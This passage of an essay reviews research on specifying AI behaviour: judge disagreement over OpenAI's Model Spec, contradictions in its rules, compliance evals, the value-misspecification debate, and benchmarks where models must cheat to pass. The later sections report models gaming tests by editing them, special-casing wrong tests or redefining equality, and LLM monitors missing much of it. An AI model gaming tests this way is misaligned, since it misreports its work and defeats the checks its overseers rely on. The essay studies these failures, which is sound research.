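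A more informative test used only the five OpenAI models, which share the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 acted as judges, although o3 was also one of the five models under test. Each judge received the full document and classified every answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and an answer passed if at least two judges called it compliant. The researchers did this for three samples of 1,000 requests:

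| Sample | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five models give very different answers and none complies with the written principles, the principles are probably at fault. They found examples that support this, such as requests for risky information that may have a legitimate research use. Refusing such a request violates the principle "assume best intentions", while answering it violates a safety principle.

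The statistics are weaker evidence than the examples. Even if the text is clear, a difficult request can make models disagree and make all of them fail. At least one OpenAI model gave passing responses to about 95 per cent of the requests on which models disagreed most. The text therefore seems to allow an acceptable answer in nearly all of these cases, and many of the failures must have other causes.

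Zhang and colleagues also count it as a defect when very different answers all comply with the specification. In their example, a user in a dangerous situation wants to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested safer means of protection while others offered no alternative. I don't think this shows that the specification is incomplete. Permitting both answers is a definite verdict, just as it is when a hospital rule permits either of two triage decisions. OpenAI may still want to require the more helpful answer.

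The judges' disagreements are better evidence of gaps. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 per cent and o3 36 per cent. On average, two judges agreed on 72 per cent of answers. Judges who flagged 40 per cent of answers at random would agree on 52 per cent, so these three agreed 20 points more often than chance, out of a possible 48. That ratio, 0.42, is Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

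According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the text and few from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. The text didn't say whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy, and OpenAI could add that information in one sentence.

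### Contradictions in the text itself

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out two problems with using disagreement between models to find contradictions in a specification, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, so two models may disagree because of their training rather than a contradiction in the spec. And if all the models happen to resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing them won't reveal it.

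Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text. They divided the August 2026 version into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behaviour and context such as exceptions and examples. Checking all 81,810 pairs of rules would have been expensive, so they sorted related rules of equal authority into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a situation in which two rules apply, explain why no answer satisfies both, and show that the context does not resolve the conflict.

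This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Simpler methods did worse. Putting the whole document into one prompt and asking for contradictions produced 16 candidates, none of them real. Keeping the groups but not requiring the three-part justification produced 221 candidates, of which only three were real.

In one of the confirmed cases, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids adding comments to output that another program will read, and another requires the model to point out false premises. In another case, local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it both to obey the law and to disclose the omission.

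At least one of the five seems doubtful. A parent who has put a child at risk asks the model to tell her she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the model "may" follow norms of politeness to avoid worsening people's worries about themselves, and another rule forbids flattery. But a model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, because the first allows such politeness without requiring it.

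In these cases no answer meets every requirement, so more training data of the same kind would not help. But contradictions in a document do not show that people's values are contradictory. OpenAI can remove each contradiction by stating which rule takes priority, and Xie and colleagues report that the company has begun to discuss them. Their method may have missed other contradictions, including those that arise only when three or more rules apply together.

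Disagreement between models can also help authors correct a text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from several companies apply the same written definitions to real conversations. Where they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a correction, which a person reviews. The models have to come from different companies because related models tend to share biases and may read an ambiguous passage the same way.

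### Following principles that are clear

Models also break clear rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts that cover the text-only parts of the Model Spec. In one prompt, a developer has instructed a bot to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. The developer's instruction has more authority, so a model that writes three haiku has failed even though the specification is clear.

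GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. Part of the improvement arose because OpenAI had changed the document after training the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, reported broadly similar results for the top models, with averages of 84 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's principles and 79 per cent for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's.

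Guo and Wolfe gave their grader a short note for each prompt explaining what counts as compliance. They write that the Model Spec is enough in theory, but that the notes made the grading more accurate. Evidently the grader did not always reach the intended verdict from the Model Spec alone. OpenAI lists several other reasons why its models fall short of the document. For example, training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

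These results also bear on Arvan's 2024 argument, cited by Smart and colleagues, that aligning language models is impossible because any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many misaligned functions. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the data, good behaviour on new prompts would be extremely rare. Yet GPT-4o, first released in 2024, complied with most of a set of prompts published in 2026. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the number of possible functions matters less than which of them training favours.

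### Does a model's knowledge of values solve the problem?

A model that follows most of a long document about good behaviour has learned a lot about what people want. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's grasp of ethics weakens an old argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that alignment is hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated that argument with Mickey Mouse, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because its instructions leave out everything else Mickey cares about.

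Barnett distinguishes specifying a function that measures how good any outcome is from getting an AI system to pursue good outcomes. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to completing the specification task about as well as an ordinary person would, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. People can use these verdicts, unlike the knowledge of a system that understands human values but lies about them or stays silent. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that systems must learn values from data, because programmers cannot write them by hand.

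GPT-4's verdicts are evidence that a learned specification of limited size can be good, which is enough to refute the stronger forms of the counting argument. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that MIRI expected advanced AI never to understand them, or that GPT-4's verdicts are complete. The standard of an ordinary person is less definite than it sounds, because a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed about a third of the DICES conversations.

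#### Understanding a value without pursuing it

In Barnett's summary, MIRI's researchers reply that the hard part was always getting an AI system to care about human values. A con artist may understand exactly what a victim wants and use that knowledge to rob them. Soares has written that most of the difficulty lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Barnett answers that MIRI's earlier work presented it as hard both to specify human values and to get an AI system to care about them. For example, the broom in Soares's talk does care about its instructions and follows them too well.

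Barnett seems right about the history, and MIRI's researchers may well be right about where most of the difficulty lies now. But their reply does not support the claim that values cannot be specified, because a better specification would not help if a system knows what people want and does something else.

#### A judge under pressure

Other critics argue that a more powerful system needs a more accurate specification, because strong optimisation of a flawed proxy tends to exploit its rare errors. A learned judge may have such errors even if it judges ordinary cases as well as a person does.

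Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and fairly points out that in his early essays Yudkowsky asked only for the verdicts a person would give. But human-level judgement is a low standard for the objective of a powerful optimiser, because people make mistakes when someone searches for a way to win their approval, as a surgeon might by quoting the survival rate instead of the death rate.

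Experiments give some idea of how reliable current model judges are. *ProgramBench* (2026) tested whether language models could rebuild programs from scratch. In one version, the models had internet access and instructions not to cheat, and nine model judges from three families looked for cheating. For the three stronger models, a majority of the judges flagged 20 to 36 per cent of the tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of the tasks.

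If a single dissenting judge counts as disagreement, the majority verdict may still be good. Nine judges who each make independent errors on 6 per cent of tasks would disagree on 43 per cent of them, but the majority would be wrong on only about one in 12,500. Errors that most judges share are more dangerous, because a system that searches for answers the judges will approve will tend to find them.

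### Passing tests by breaking the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) devised an experiment in which a system can get full marks only by violating its specification. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible answers. No correct program can pass, so a model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

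The models could read and edit the tests but were told not to change them. Some edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems, models cheated far less often under stricter instructions. They attempted the conflicting tasks under four versions of the instructions. The loosest told them to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible. The strictest told them to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the description. Between the loosest and strictest versions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

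The loosest instructions leave out which demand takes priority, so some of the cheating under them may come from models guessing what the user wanted. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) studies such guesses directly by measuring whether models follow the documentation or the tests when the two conflict. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, followed the documentation 83 per cent of the time. But missing information cannot explain all the cheating Zhong and colleagues found, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 per cent of the tasks when they simply dropped the demand to pass the tests from the instructions.

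SWE-bench, whose tasks involve larger programs with many files, gives clearer evidence of failures not caused by missing information. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, even under strict instructions that told it what to do when the tests were wrong. Looser instructions raised the rate on the conflicting tasks only to 66 per cent.

Letting the models end a task by asking for human help reduced cheating more. In the standard set-up, they had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received feedback about failed tests. With the option to stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

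Zhong and colleagues also tested language models as monitors. The models detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. A developer who used such a monitor as the reward in training would therefore reward much of the cheating on the harder tasks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files, some of which would not compile. If GPT-5 faced the same 348 tasks, its cheating rate on the sound ones must be between 72 and 90 per cent for the one-off version and between 43 and 67 per cent for the conflicting version. The conclusion that it often cheated therefore still holds.

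More recent models differ greatly in how often they break the rules on other benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts passes that break the rules of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It covers the tasks that all the tested models from one developer appeared to solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on 10 of 78 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 of 67 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on none of 68. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

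These rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because a model can pass Terminal-Bench without cheating. GPT-6 Astra had no recorded cheating on 68 tasks, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. Still, the difference between two models from the same company suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. *Why do models task game* reports weak evidence in the same direction. Across many models, those that cheat more on long tasks also more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. A more detailed task description would probably do little to change such a general habit.
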